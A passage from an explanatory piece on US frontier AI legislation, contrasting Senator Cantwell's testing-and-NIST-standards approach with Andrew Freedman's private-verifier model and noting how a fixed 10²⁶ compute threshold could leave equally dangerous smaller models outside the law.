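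Cantwell would respond with continuous testing and regular updates to NIST's standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the first FRONTIER Act, would instead rely on competing private verifiers. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. The 10²⁶ threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill illustrates his point. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.
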